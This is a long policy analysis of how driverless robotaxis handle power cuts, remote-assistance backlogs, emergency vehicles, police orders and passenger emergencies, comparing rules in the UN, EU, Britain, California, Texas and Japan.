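On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city's total. Traffic lights went dark across entire districts. Waymo's robotaxis were carrying passengers at the time, and many stopped at or in the middle of junctions and stayed there. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

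In California, drivers must treat a dead signal as a stop sign in every direction, and Waymo had programmed its ADS to do so. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explained that the ADS sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that the signal was out before crossing. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. They usually arrived one at a time, but during the power cut so many arrived together that a backlog formed, and cars waited at junctions for an answer while traffic built up behind them.

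The company stated that its vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which is good evidence that the basic behaviour worked. It did not say how many vehicles got stuck, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the post. A large number of successes is also little reassurance if the failures are concentrated in the same few streets.

Waymo announced that it would improve its emergency procedures, update its training for first responders, and send information about power cuts to the whole fleet so that the ADS could cross dark signals more decisively. The last change deals with the cause most directly, because it removes requests instead of adding people to answer them. But the ADS must now rely on the company's information being right and reaching the car, and a power cut can also take down mobile networks.

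### The capacity of remote assistance

Remote assistants are useful for a second opinion on something unusual, such as a hand-written detour sign. One assistant can serve many vehicles because few need help at once. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, for roughly 3,000 vehicles.

Vehicles wait much longer for help when their requests have a common cause. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 vehicles has ten assistants, each vehicle asks for help once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is 500 requests an hour, enough to keep about four assistants busy, so a vehicle seldom waits. Now suppose the traffic lights go out and each vehicle has a question after every 12 minutes of driving. If all the vehicles kept moving, they would send 5,000 requests an hour, but ten assistants can answer only 1,200. Each vehicle therefore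 gets an answer once every 50 minutes on average, driving for 12 of those minutes and standing still for the other 38. At any moment, about 760 of the 1,000 vehicles are waiting in the road.

The figures are invented, but they show why an average staffing ratio is not very informative. An assessor should ask what happens to the queue if every vehicle in a district has the same problem within five minutes, and what the ADS does when nobody answers. The performance requirements in the EU regulation make remote operators optional. A company that uses them must provide cameras and a way for passengers to call, but the requirements set no response time or minimum number of staff.

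### When a whole fleet stops at once

Robotaxis had stopped in groups before San Francisco's power cut. *Wired* reported that nearly 60 Cruise vehicles lost contact with the company's servers one night in June 2022, and that some blocked streets for much of the next 90 minutes or so. A larger stoppage occurred on the evening of 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, one of the biggest robotaxi markets in China, when at least 100 vehicles from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road and left passengers stranded in traffic. Wuhan's police gave a system failure as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries.

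The trigger in San Francisco was outside the company, while in Wuhan, according to the police account, it was in a system that the vehicles shared. The individual vehicles may have had no faults in either city, so an inspector could have examined any one of them the day before and found nothing wrong.

Type approval assesses one vehicle of a type and treats its failures as if they were independent of other vehicles' failures. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis spends one hour a year stopped in a traffic lane. If those hours are spread randomly over the year, a city will usually have no stopped robotaxis, and a tow truck can deal with them one at a time. If they all fall in the same hour, the city will have 1,000 blocked lanes at once. The rate per vehicle is the same in both cases, so a safety case that reports only this rate does not show the difference.

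The harm also grows faster than the number of stopped vehicles. Traffic can get round one stopped car, but a hundred also block the alternative routes and delay the crews sent to clear them. The most likely causes of so many stops at once, such as a power cut, an earthquake or a network failure, also lead to calls for fire engines. Human drivers are less likely to stop all at once because they do not share a server or a software version, although they can still jam a city during a power cut.

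An authority would therefore have to assess the fleet as well as the vehicle. It could require the company to list everything its vehicles share, including maps, servers, the mobile network and remote staff, and to show what happens when each one fails at the busiest hour. The company could demonstrate much of this in simulation and some of it with a drill, such as cutting off remote assistance to twenty vehicles on a closed site. The results would also depend on fleet size. Waymo's trouble came from using a procedure that was safe for 50 vehicles at a much larger scale, so the authority would need to repeat the assessment as the fleet grows.

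### The questions left for the second phase

UN delegates know about several of these gaps. When they drafted the guidance on reporting failures to reach an MRC, they removed the provisions about the stop location. They agreed to revisit, in the next phase, cases where the location may have contributed to a collision before the vehicle moved off. SAE pointed out that manufacturers need not report a stop in an unsafe place or a conflict with other traffic during an MRC.

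In September 2026, Canada proposed requiring the ADS to select an MRC as well as try to reach it, and mentioning possible "resting positions" in the text, such as in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot. The edit is modest, but a duty to select implies a choice between places, which an assessor can examine. A British paper of the same month, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists open questions about how to define an MRC, how to assess its risk, and what the ADS and the manufacturer must do afterwards. It covers stops after collisions, faults, ODD exits, failed handovers and "remote termination", in which someone disables the system from a distance. One practical problem is whether the vehicle should keep recording data after it leaves its ODD and the feature switches off. If it doesn't, investigators may have no record of what happened while the vehicle stood in the road.

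Britain also tried to sort out remote support. Its October paper distinguishes four activities:

- remote termination, which disables an ADS feature until someone lifts the order
- remote fleet management, in which staff only observe
- remote assistance, in which they give information while the ADS drives
- remote driving, in which a person at a distance does the driving

The paper suggests first agreeing on definitions, without adding new duties, and then perhaps writing requirements for how an ADS must perform when expected support does not arrive. The second step would address what happened in San Francisco. Final drafts are not due until January 2029, so companies will probably expand their fleets considerably before any such requirement applies.

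### The case for keeping the stop as the default

Every alternative to stopping, including any that the Cruise and Waymo cases might suggest, requires more of a system that has just lost some of its abilities. At 50 km/h, a car that cannot detect its surroundings travels 14 metres every second. An ADS that has lost its position on the map may fail to detect that it is on a level crossing, and one programmed to avoid stopping in tunnels may keep driving into smoke. Stopping is also easy to test, easy for other people to understand, and possible with very little working equipment. It makes matters much worse in some places, but a vehicle spends little of its time in them.

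Even so, stopping works better as a default if the vehicle first tries to drive slowly to a place off the road, and brakes in its lane only when it cannot do so safely. Manufacturers can mark level crossings, tunnels, junctions and fire station exits on the map as places where the vehicle should avoid stopping. This costs little and needs no new sensors, although a car that has lost power or steering will still occasionally stop in one of them.

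After a collision, the preference should be reversed. A vehicle that may have hit a person should stay still until someone, or a sensor that can detect what is under the car, has confirmed that moving is safe. The vehicle will sometimes block a lane unnecessarily, which on a motorway puts its passengers in real danger. An exception for fire or an approaching train would be reasonable, but one to keep traffic flowing would not.

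The case for stopping does not apply to a dead traffic light. The ADS at the junction could sense its surroundings and was working, and the law already specified what drivers should do. The ADS stopped because it was uncertain and could request help from a person. If the manufacturer can show that its vehicles treat dark signals correctly, they should proceed after a short wait without requesting help. If it cannot, it should withdraw them from the affected streets as soon as the lights fail, while the roads are still clear enough for them to leave.

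## Emergency vehicles, police orders and disaster scenes

The traffic code specifies what a car should do at a dead traffic light, but near a crash, a fire or a shooting, a police officer or firefighter may direct the car instead, and may order something the code forbids, such as driving over a kerb. The ADS, or someone acting for it, has to notice the officer or firefighter, understand the order and carry it out, often within seconds. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that the US regulator had identified a "pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews and was demanding a solution from the companies.

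### From the siren to the officer in the driver's seat

The ADS first has to detect the siren, the lights or the person giving signals. Flashing lights, which attract a human driver's attention, can make camera-based detection less reliable. In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Fujitsu tested five dashcams with driver-assistance functions and four open-source object detectors. As the emergency lights flashed, the software's confidence score for detecting a car rose and fell, especially in the dark. Robotaxis also have lidar and microphones, so the result doesn't directly apply to them, but it is a good reason to test them with emergency lights flashing.

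Some things an ADS must detect are much harder to notice than an ambulance. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a driverless Waymo drove through police tape on 20 November 2026 while officers were investigating a crash. A car could do that because its sensors missed the thin plastic strip, or because its software detected the strip but classified it as litter.

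The vehicle must next work out what the emergency crew wants. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers held back traffic on Interstate 280 while debris was cleared from the road, a routine manoeuvre called a traffic break. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how a driverless Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, hesitated, and returned to the line after officers closed the gap. The Highway Patrol confirmed this sequence of events. The Waymo's software apparently treated the row of patrol cars as an obstruction to get round, whereas human drivers generally understand that such a row across a motorway means nobody may pass.

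Emergency vehicles also move in ways that other traffic does not. In August 2023, a fire engine and a Cruise robotaxi collided at a San Francisco junction. Cruise said its ADS had detected the siren but had difficulty predicting the fire engine's path because it was in the oncoming lane to get past a red light.

Once the ADS has recognised the request, it still has to choose a manoeuvre that helps. In early 2026, a Waymo on its way to collect a passenger stopped across a street in Austin, Texas, in front of an ambulance responding to a mass shooting. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way (CBS News, *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*). If so, the ADS detected the ambulance and correctly decided to move, but chose a manoeuvre that put the car broadside across the street.

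When the ADS cannot solve the problem, a person has to take over. In Austin, a police officer spoke to Waymo's staff through the car's speakers. CBS News reported that the officer then got in and drove the car away, but The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* reports that the officer got the company to move it to a nearby parking garage. Both methods depend on someone at the company answering. An officer can drive the car only if it has a steering wheel, which some newer robotaxis lack.

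Robert Luckritz, the head of the local ambulance service, said his crews reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the obstruction had affected any patient. The person waiting for the Waymo estimated that it blocked the street for a couple of minutes, so the ambulance in the video was probably not the first to arrive. If only one ambulance had been nearby, that delay could have mattered a great deal.

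### Duties on the vehicle

Under the UN rules, an ADS must have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from road safety agents, such as police officers. The UK proposed guidance on this requirement in April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, the instructions might be to pull over, give way, stop after a collision, move out of the way, avoid a particular road or not overtake. Officers might give them using lights, sirens, audio messages, written signs or messages on a patrol car's light bar.

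The ADS need not do all of this itself. It may hand over control to a fallback user, if there is one, and a manufacturer may also rely on remote staff or let the officer drive. This is realistic, since no developer can program a response to every order a police officer might give. But a manufacturer could argue that stopping and calling for help is a strategy for every order on the list, even "move out of the way", when stopping would leave the vehicle in the way. An authority should therefore ask which orders the ADS can carry out alone and how long the others take.

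The British pilot scheme has firmer wording. *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the government's guidance for first responders, requires a vehicle to be able to receive and understand the signals that authorised people commonly use, and to follow their directions. Authorised people include the emergency services, motorway traffic officers, the Border Force and workers directing traffic at roadworks. When an emergency vehicle is on a call, however, the pilot vehicle is expected to react appropriately "in accordance with existing traffic rules". The robotaxi with an ambulance behind it at a red light would therefore have to wait for green. Government experts assess how the vehicle responds to emergency vehicles through the safety case.

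California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its ADS is designed to obey traffic law except when breaking it is necessary for the safety of the occupants or other road users. This comes much closer to permitting a car to creep over the stop line than the EU regulation does, which simply requires the car to follow national traffic rules. A patient inside the ambulance is arguably a road user, but on a literal reading a patient waiting at home for the ambulance is not, though the delay may harm that person more.

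### Duties on the company

The other kind of duty requires a company to file a plan, train emergency crews or answer a telephone. It can do all of this well while its vehicles drive badly around fire engines, but these duties are still useful because they determine how long a failure lasts.

California's legislature passed a law on this in 2024, after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials, and the Department of Motor Vehicles put it into detailed rules in April 2026. Since 1 July 2026, a company deploying Level 4 or 5 vehicles has had to certify that:

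- it staffs an emergency telephone line whenever its vehicles are on public roads, and answers within 30 seconds
- an official standing near the vehicle can reach remote staff within 30 seconds through a voice device
- remote staff can immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs
- it will direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency message
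- it trains police and firefighters to use the override system, if the vehicle has one

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. These figures come from the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing in June. A 30-second limit on answering calls would have been a great improvement, but the certification sets no deadline for moving the car.

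The remote staff who answer must also have "situational awareness" of the vehicle. They may be working in another country, since the department accepts foreign driving licences for them. An agent abroad with good camera views may understand the scene, but an auditor should test this with an unannounced call at night.

The certification covers only vehicles rated at less than 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The same rules allow much heavier driverless lorries on California's roads, and these can block more of a street. Remote staff responsible for the lorries must follow first responders' directions on detours, but the certification's 30-second and two-minute limits do not apply to them. Even for the lighter vehicles, the requirement for a voice device might not survive a court challenge. Inside Global Tech notes that it potentially encroaches on vehicle design, which NHTSA regulates.

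In Britain, most of what companies should do for emergency crews during the pilots is expected or recommended, not required. *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* expects companies to provide training and recommends an emergency contact who is available whenever the vehicles are operating or parked in a public place, but it doesn't set a response time. The vehicles need no external sign that they are automated. Officers can recognise them by their sensors, by a list of number plates that companies are encouraged to share, or by a marker in the national vehicle database. Before granting a permit for a passenger service, the government must consult the emergency services that the service is likely to affect substantially.

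An officer who takes manual control of a British pilot vehicle is also liable for its movements until someone else has control. To return control to the ADS, the officer must follow the company's procedure and try to check that the handover has worked. These rules are logical, but they may make a constable hesitate to get into an unfamiliar car that is blocking an ambulance. A short statutory provision protecting officers who act reasonably would help.

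Texas relies mainly on a plan in which companies must explain to first responders how to reach a support specialist, recognise whether the vehicle is driving itself, and remove it from the road or tow it. The state's general requirement to obey traffic law also covers giving way to emergency vehicles.

Since April 2023, Japan has required a company running a Level 4 service to have a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and a designated supervisor, either in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring post. If automated operation ends on the road, the supervisor must deal with police instructions or an approaching emergency vehicle. After a crash, a remote supervisor must notify the fire service and send a member of staff to the scene. Japan is the only one of these countries whose law clearly requires the company to send someone.

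| Regime | What the vehicle must do | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Have strategies for detecting and responding to officers' instructions | May use remote staff, or let the officer drive, for part of the response |
| EU regulation | Respond to emergency vehicles and police in normal driving, within traffic law | Provide cameras and a way for passengers to call, if it uses remote operators |
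| British pilots | Understand and follow authorised people's directions | File an incident plan. Training and an emergency contact are only expected or recommended |
| California | Obey traffic law, with an exception for safety | File a responder plan, answer in 30 seconds, order vehicles out of an area in two minutes |
| Texas | Be able to obey traffic law | File a responder plan |
| Japan | Operate within the conditions of its permit | Appoint a supervisor and send staff to crashes |

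### Notices of non-compliance

For years, California police could not issue a ticket when a driverless car broke the law, because traffic tickets are written to a driver. Since 1 July 2026, they have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company responsible for the car. The company must forward the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. The department can then demand video and sensor data.

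After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers, and the company itself forwards the complaint to its regulator, the California DMV. The California State Assembly pointed out that police have no duty to send the DMV a copy and no clear way to check that the notice arrived. The DMV does require the officer to send a copy when the notice does not follow a traffic stop, such as when a robotaxi drives past a crash scene without stopping. Extending this requirement to every notice would be simple.

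A notice carries no set penalty. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, argued in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that keeping count of the notices might be enough to motivate it. I would put more weight on the department's other new power, to reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours without suspending its permit. Twenty notices about fire engines in one district would give officials a good reason to use it.

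### Clearing a disaster area

Police and fire crews sometimes need an area cleared of traffic, for example around a gas leak. Under California's two-minute rule, an official sends an "emergency geofencing message" that marks the area and the time, and the company must direct its vehicles to leave the area or keep out.

The earlier wording, shown in California DMV (2026), barred automated vehicles from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message allowed travel to resume. Commenters objected that this exceeded the 2024 law, and the department agreed. The narrower version, recorded in California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), requires the company to issue the direction to its fleet. A company that sends the direction in time therefore meets this duty even if some of its cars are still blocking the street an hour later.

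In two minutes, a robotaxi travelling at 30 km/h covers a kilometre, so it could be well outside the area when the official sends the message and deep inside when the direction arrives. The direction also depends on a working link to the car. California requires companies to monitor their vehicles through a redundant communications network and to describe what happens if the link fails. These precautions are useful, but a wildfire can disable two networks at once if their equipment is on the same hillside.

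Sending every robotaxi away may also harm the people who most need one, such as residents without a car in the path of a fire. The rule provides for keeping vehicles out, so an official who wanted them to collect people would need a separate arrangement with the company. Police also sometimes direct evacuees down the wrong side of the road to get more cars out. An ADS that followed such an order would have to ignore lane markings, signs and probably its own map for several kilometres. Cities in fire-prone areas should agree on an evacuation procedure with the companies in advance and rehearse it with real vehicles.

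### What the incident records can show

San Francisco has the longest record of robotaxis obstructing emergency crews. In January 2023, the county's transport authority asked the state to refuse Waymo permission for citywide commercial service, citing a series of emergency calls about stopped or erratic automated vehicles. Some of the stops lasted minutes and others hours. By August, the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had counted 55 cases that year in which robotaxis interfered with her department's work. After further obstructions that month and the collision with the fire engine, Cruise agreed to halve its fleet. These incidents involved older software, and Cruise no longer runs robotaxis, so they are poor evidence of how today's vehicles behave.

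Austin's city government has published a log of complaints about automated vehicles since 2023. The log includes only what residents and crews report, and many of the newest cases come from bystanders' phones. AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026) describes a hotel guest's video of an empty Waymo blocking a fire engine on 14 September. CBS News quotes a lawyer who follows such cases as saying that a Waymo carrying a passenger in Atlanta drove past emergency vehicles into an active crime scene.

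Videos and complaints show that a failure can happen, and repeated ones show that nobody has fixed it, but they do not give a failure rate. Suppose a company has 3,000 robotaxis, each meets five emergency vehicles a day, and one encounter in 10,000 goes wrong. The company would have about 550 failures a year, which any regulator would call a pattern, although the vehicles would have responded properly 99.99% of the time. If one encounter in 100 went wrong, there would be about 55,000 failures. Without a count of encounters, an outsider can hardly tell how well the vehicles drive.

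Human drivers block ambulances too, and some viewers of the Austin video blamed people in the other lane for not making room. A fair comparison would need the same count for human drivers. Still, a paramedic can shout at a human driver, who will usually respond at once.

California has started to collect better data by requiring companies to report each "immobilisation". They must state how long the vehicle was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene, and whether several vehicles stopped at once. A stop counts only if the vehicle is in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves or drives it. The Austin stop would probably count if the officer drove the car away. A car that delays an ambulance for two minutes and then moves off by itself would not count, and neither would one that drives through police tape. In both of these cases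 the ADS keeps working but does the wrong thing, which is a failure in the second or third step of the response.

A better record would start from each encounter between a robotaxi and an emergency vehicle. Robotaxis already detect sirens and flashing lights, so a company could log each detection, how long the robotaxi took to clear the way, and whether a person had to intervene. Fire engines and ambulances record their own positions, and an analyst could use those positions to find encounters that the robotaxi failed to detect.

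### The French method for writing test scenarios

Testers need situations that have not happened yet, as well as those recorded in a city's incident log. The French transport ministry's method of July 2022 is a systematic way to produce these new situations. DGITM developed it from scenarios supplied by a working group under the Gendarmerie, so officers who direct traffic contributed to it.

The method has five axes, or dimensions:

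1. the fixed surroundings, such as the number of lanes, the signs and the bends
2. the manoeuvre that the automated vehicle intends to make
3. the encounter with a priority vehicle or an officer
4. the vehicle's response
5. anything that makes the response harder, such as rain or a van that hides the officer

Testers combine the first, second, third and fifth axes. On a road with separate carriageways, for example, the priority vehicle may be standing in the automated vehicle's lane, in the lane to the left or right, or between two lanes, or it may be approaching from behind in any of three lanes. Each of these seven positions can occur with or without another vehicle alongside, and in good visibility or at the limit of the ODD, which makes 28 scenarios. The method lists 23 intended manoeuvres, from overtaking to leaving a parking space, so there are 644 combinations before testers vary the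 speeds. They have to remove the many combinations that make no sense.

Besides obvious tests, such as an ambulance approaching from behind, this procedure identifies cases that people forget, such as a parked fire engine straddling two lanes while the automated vehicle is changing lanes. It also separates priority vehicles driving normally from those at "critical speed", meaning above the limit or faster than the surrounding traffic. Vehicles at critical speed will be harder to predict for an ADS that bases its predictions on ordinary traffic.

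The method's main limitation is that every scenario on its third axis starts with a priority vehicle or an officer's order. Police tape is neither, so a tester would have to add it. The method also leaves out failures of the ADS and of the data connection, although DGITM expects vehicles to use connectivity when they respond. A vehicle could therefore pass every scenario with a remote assistant's help and still fail when the network is busy.

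The fourth axis is empty for now because the right response depends on the scene. For example, where a car should stop for a police officer depends on where the officer is standing and which gesture the officer makes. Testers therefore need a police officer's judgement as well as timing measurements.

Of the three senses of coverage, the first is met almost everywhere, since nearly all authorities address emergency vehicles and police orders. How far companies must demonstrate that coverage depends on the examples each authority insists on seeing. Britain reviews the safety case, while Texas mostly takes the company's word. The provisions compared here set no maximum failure rate, so a company can comply without quantifying anything. Disaster areas are less well covered. California addresses keeping vehicles out of them, but not the harder task of driving through an evacuation under police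 direction.

### What emergency crews want and how companies reply

Emergency crews mostly want automated vehicles to keep clear without needing attention. Nicholson told California regulators in 2023 that it was not her firefighters' job to babysit the companies' vehicles. When a vehicle gets stuck, crews want a person who answers at once and a way to move it themselves. Few fire captains could contact Waymo's chief executive personally, as San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, ended up doing during the power cut to demand that the robotaxis leave the streets.

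Companies respond by training people, improving their software and cooperating case by case. Waymo said in December 2025 that it had trained more than 25,000 first responders. After the Austin shooting, an ambulance service spokesperson told reporters that the officer had followed an established protocol and that crews train for unresponsive driverless cars. The street was clear within minutes, so the training worked.

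But training shifts part of the burden of a company's failures to the public. If 25,000 responders each spend one hour on it, that adds up to about 14 years of full-time work, at 1,800 hours a year, and each new vehicle design or company adds more. At a shooting, an officer who is moving a car can't look for the gunman. Training is a sensible precaution while failures are rare, but a regulator shouldn't accept it in place of a vehicle that gets out of the way. Companies could at least agree on one procedure for all their vehicles, so that firefighters don't have to remember where each brand puts its door release.

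### Orders from impostors

An automated vehicle that obeys anyone who looks like a police officer will also obey an impostor in uniform. Impostors can fool human drivers too, but a driver can ask questions or notice something suspicious, such as a twenty-year-old patrol car.

Strict checks would also make vehicles refuse some genuine orders. Suppose there is one false order for every 1,000 genuine ones, and a check catches 99% of false orders but wrongly rejects 2% of genuine ones. The vehicle would refuse about 20 real officers, including some at the scene of a fire, for each impostor it caught.

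How thoroughly an order is checked should depend on what it would achieve. Checking a simple order to stop gains little, because anyone can stop a robotaxi by stepping in front of it. An impostor would gain much more from an order to unlock the doors, hand over the steering wheel or clear a whole district. For these orders, remote staff could look through the vehicle's cameras and call the police control room on a number they already have. California's procedure for geofencing messages leaves time for such precautions, since a company has 30 business days to set up the connection after an official asks to use it. Under the British guidance, an authorised responder who passes manual control to someone else should verify that person's authority.

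An order to pull over is harder for an ADS to handle when the car is carrying a passenger, because someone impersonating the police with a flashing light bought online may be trying to reach that passenger. A cautious human driver who doubts an unmarked car may put on the hazard lights, drive slowly to a well-lit place and telephone the police before stopping. An ADS could do the same if the police had agreed to it beforehand and would recognise the slow drive as compliance.

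## Passengers in danger and crimes involving the vehicle

A robotaxi that pulls over for a man posing as a police officer may obey every traffic rule and still put its passenger in danger. Good driving also doesn't help a passenger who collapses in the back seat. Taxi drivers deal with such events even though they aren't part of driving. In Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*, Philip Koopman calls human drivers "the captain of the ship" and asks who the captain is when a computer can only navigate traffic.

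### The means a passenger has

A passenger in trouble can ask the car to stop, call the company's staff, open a door or change the destination. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* reports that Waymo passengers can change the destination in the app and reach staff with a button on the car's screen. They can also call 911 through the app, which alerts staff at the same time. Anchorage Daily News' *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024) reports that staff can stop the car or change its destination on request, but cannot choose its route.

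The rules differ in which of these means they require:

| Means | EU type approval | British passenger permit | California passenger permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to stop | Required | Not named | Not named |
| Call to staff | Required if the safety concept includes remote operators | Required | Required |
| Way out of the car | Required once the car is standing still | Evacuation procedures required | Plan for safe exit required |
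| Change of destination | Operators may do it | Not named | Not named |
| Staff's view of the cabin | Required if the safety concept includes remote operators | CCTV or other monitoring required | Not named |

An inspector can check most of the EU items on the vehicle itself. But a shuttle without remote operators is not required to have a call button, so its passengers might have only their own phones to call for help.

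The British and Californian permits regulate the company instead. Under the *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, an applicant needs a safeguarding plan and a response plan for "disruptive actors". A panic button is only an example of a possible safeguard. Permit holders must report safeguarding incidents within 24 hours, and staff who deal with vulnerable passengers, even remotely, need appropriate background checks. The checks are sensible because an agent who can see into the cabin and change the destination could be a danger to passengers.

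The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) established California's requirement that companies file a Passenger Safety Plan covering, among other things, hostile individuals inside and outside the vehicle. The company must also explain how passengers who contact staff will get a "timely and complete response". This wording sets no time limit, whereas a police officer beside the car must be able to reach staff within 30 seconds. The plan has to cover assault and harassment between passengers only if the company offers shared rides.

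Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's latest plan in August 2026. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that they found the plan complete after asking for more information on children travelling alone and on passengers' safety during large disruptions. New features include a screen prompt for urgent help and a way for Waymo staff to send a replacement car when a trip is interrupted. Completeness is a weak test for an emergency plan, because a complete plan can still fail in practice. British officials also expect the operator to demonstrate how it monitors passengers, which an official could test by lying down on the back seat and timing the response.

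Some of these means can make things worse, such as a stop request, which is useful when the cabin is full of smoke but dangerous when a robber is outside. Under the European Commission's regulation, automatic doors must unlock by themselves in an emergency "when it safe to do so" (sic). The ADS therefore has to tell these situations apart, and the regulation doesn't list what the ADS should check. A manual release that works only from the inside would leave that judgement to the passenger. It would not help someone who is unconscious or cannot reach the handle, so staff also need a way to open the door.

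Passengers can also be trapped without any attacker. In January 2025, CBS News reported that a Waymo had driven a man in circles around an Arizona car park while he was on the phone to a support agent and afraid of missing his flight. The best remedy is an obvious stop control that passengers can use without help from staff. In 2026, the European Commission addressed a more dangerous possibility, that a child or dog is left inside a car that parks itself. If the parking feature is not designed for use with occupants, it must work only when no person or animal is in the car.

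### Medical emergencies and the choice of a hospital

When a passenger does not move, staff first have to find out whether the person is ill or asleep. They speak through the car's loudspeakers and look through its interior cameras, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. If the passenger doesn't answer, company protocols often require staff to call 911. Dispatchers in Austin treat the case as a possible heart attack if staff can't tell whether the passenger is breathing.

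Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, said that only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital. A taxi driver would have shaken most of the other passengers awake. Each unnecessary call occupies a crew that someone else may need, but ignoring unresponsive passengers would leave the few who are seriously ill without help. Better sensing would reduce this conflict. Some cars already have cabin radar that can detect a child's breathing, and using it to check an unresponsive passenger would let a dispatcher send a less urgent response if the passenger is breathing normally.

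None of the provisions in the table makes anyone responsible for deciding whether to drive to a hospital. Choosing a destination isn't part of the driving task, so the ADS has no duty to do it. Under the EU regulation, a remote operator may change the itinerary but doesn't have to. A conscious passenger can enter the hospital as the new destination, but if the passenger is unconscious, the decision in practice falls to a support agent, who may have no medical training, and the dispatcher the agent calls.

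Driving a passenger to hospital is often the wrong choice. In a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10% for every minute without chest compressions. If the hospital is ten minutes away, an ambulance is eight minutes away and the car is passing a busy café, stopping there may get the passenger help within two minutes. For a woman in labour, driving on may be better. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that a woman had given birth in a Waymo on the way to a San Francisco hospital. Waymo's staff had noticed unusual activity in the car and alerted 911, but the car got to the hospital before the emergency services reached her.

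The emergency dispatcher is the best person to decide where the car should go, because dispatchers know where the ambulances are and already talk callers through first aid. The company's agent would describe what the cameras show and send the car where the dispatcher wants it. A permit could require this procedure without changing the ADS. A conscious adult may refuse to go to hospital, so the agent should override the passenger's chosen destination only when the passenger can't respond.

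### Vandalism, theft and other crimes

Robotaxis are easy targets for vandals because they have no driver to object. On 10 February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo and set it on fire. That summer, the city's district attorney charged a man with slashing the tyres of 17 Waymos. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people burned several more, and the company withdrew its cars from the city centre.

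Criminal law covers these acts whether or not the car has a driver, but it usually takes effect only afterwards. The operating permit can help more while they are happening, for example by requiring a plan to withdraw cars from a street where a crowd is attacking them. Vehicle approval matters if someone has to get out of a burning car.

Los Angeles police arrested a man in January 2025 on suspicion of trying to drive off in a robotaxi, even though robotaxis report their position and film anyone who tries to steal them. EU applicants must describe how they protect the vehicle against simple unauthorised operation.

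Robotaxis could also carry suspects, drugs or stolen goods. A taxi driver might notice blood on a passenger's shirt and call the police, whereas a robotaxi will probably complete the trip. The trip leaves an account name, a payment record and perhaps a video, although a criminal can use somebody else's phone. British operators must show how they detect problems with passengers and loads during journeys. They do not have to search luggage, which would be intrusive, and taxi drivers don't do it either. But somebody should check the vehicle for people. In December 2025, a woman in Los Angeles found a man in the boot of a Waymo that had just arrived.

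The most serious possibility is that someone uses the vehicle as a weapon. In a report obtained by the *Guardian* in 2014, the FBI warned that criminals could use driverless cars as lethal weapons. An unmodified robotaxi is poorly suited to ramming a crowd because it brakes for pedestrians, so an attacker would have to drive it by hand or attack its software. An attacker could deliver a bomb without doing either, by loading it into the car and staying behind. A company can make this harder by checking who booked the trip and by not letting the car drive with luggage but no passenger.

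| Crime | Vehicle approval | Operating permit | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a car to harass passengers | General duty to protect life, but no specific response | Response plan in Britain and California | Yes, if police can identify the person |
| Arson and vandalism | A way out of the car | Response plan in Britain | Yes |
| Theft | Protection against unauthorised use in the EU | General security measures | Yes |
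| Carrying suspects or contraband | No | Monitoring of passengers and loads in Britain, but no searches | Yes, for the people responsible |
| Delivering a bomb | No | The same monitoring | Yes |

Britain's reporting rules partly reflect these differences. They classify an injury or a safeguarding incident as critical, but not "external disruptive action" that affects the service, which companies need only report without unreasonable delay. A blocked car with a frightened passenger could fit either category. Companies should report it as a safeguarding incident, because otherwise it will be recorded as a delayed trip.

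### An attacker in front of the car

In September 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and asked the woman inside for her phone number while the car waited for them to move. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes five people on e-bikes surrounding a Waymo in Los Angeles, banging on its windows and trying to open the doors. Gazetteer SF reports that a man outside another Waymo pulled a knife. A Waymo spokesman told the Anchorage Daily News in 2024 that harassment and attempts to enter a car during a ride were "extremely rare", a claim outsiders can't check without a count of incidents.

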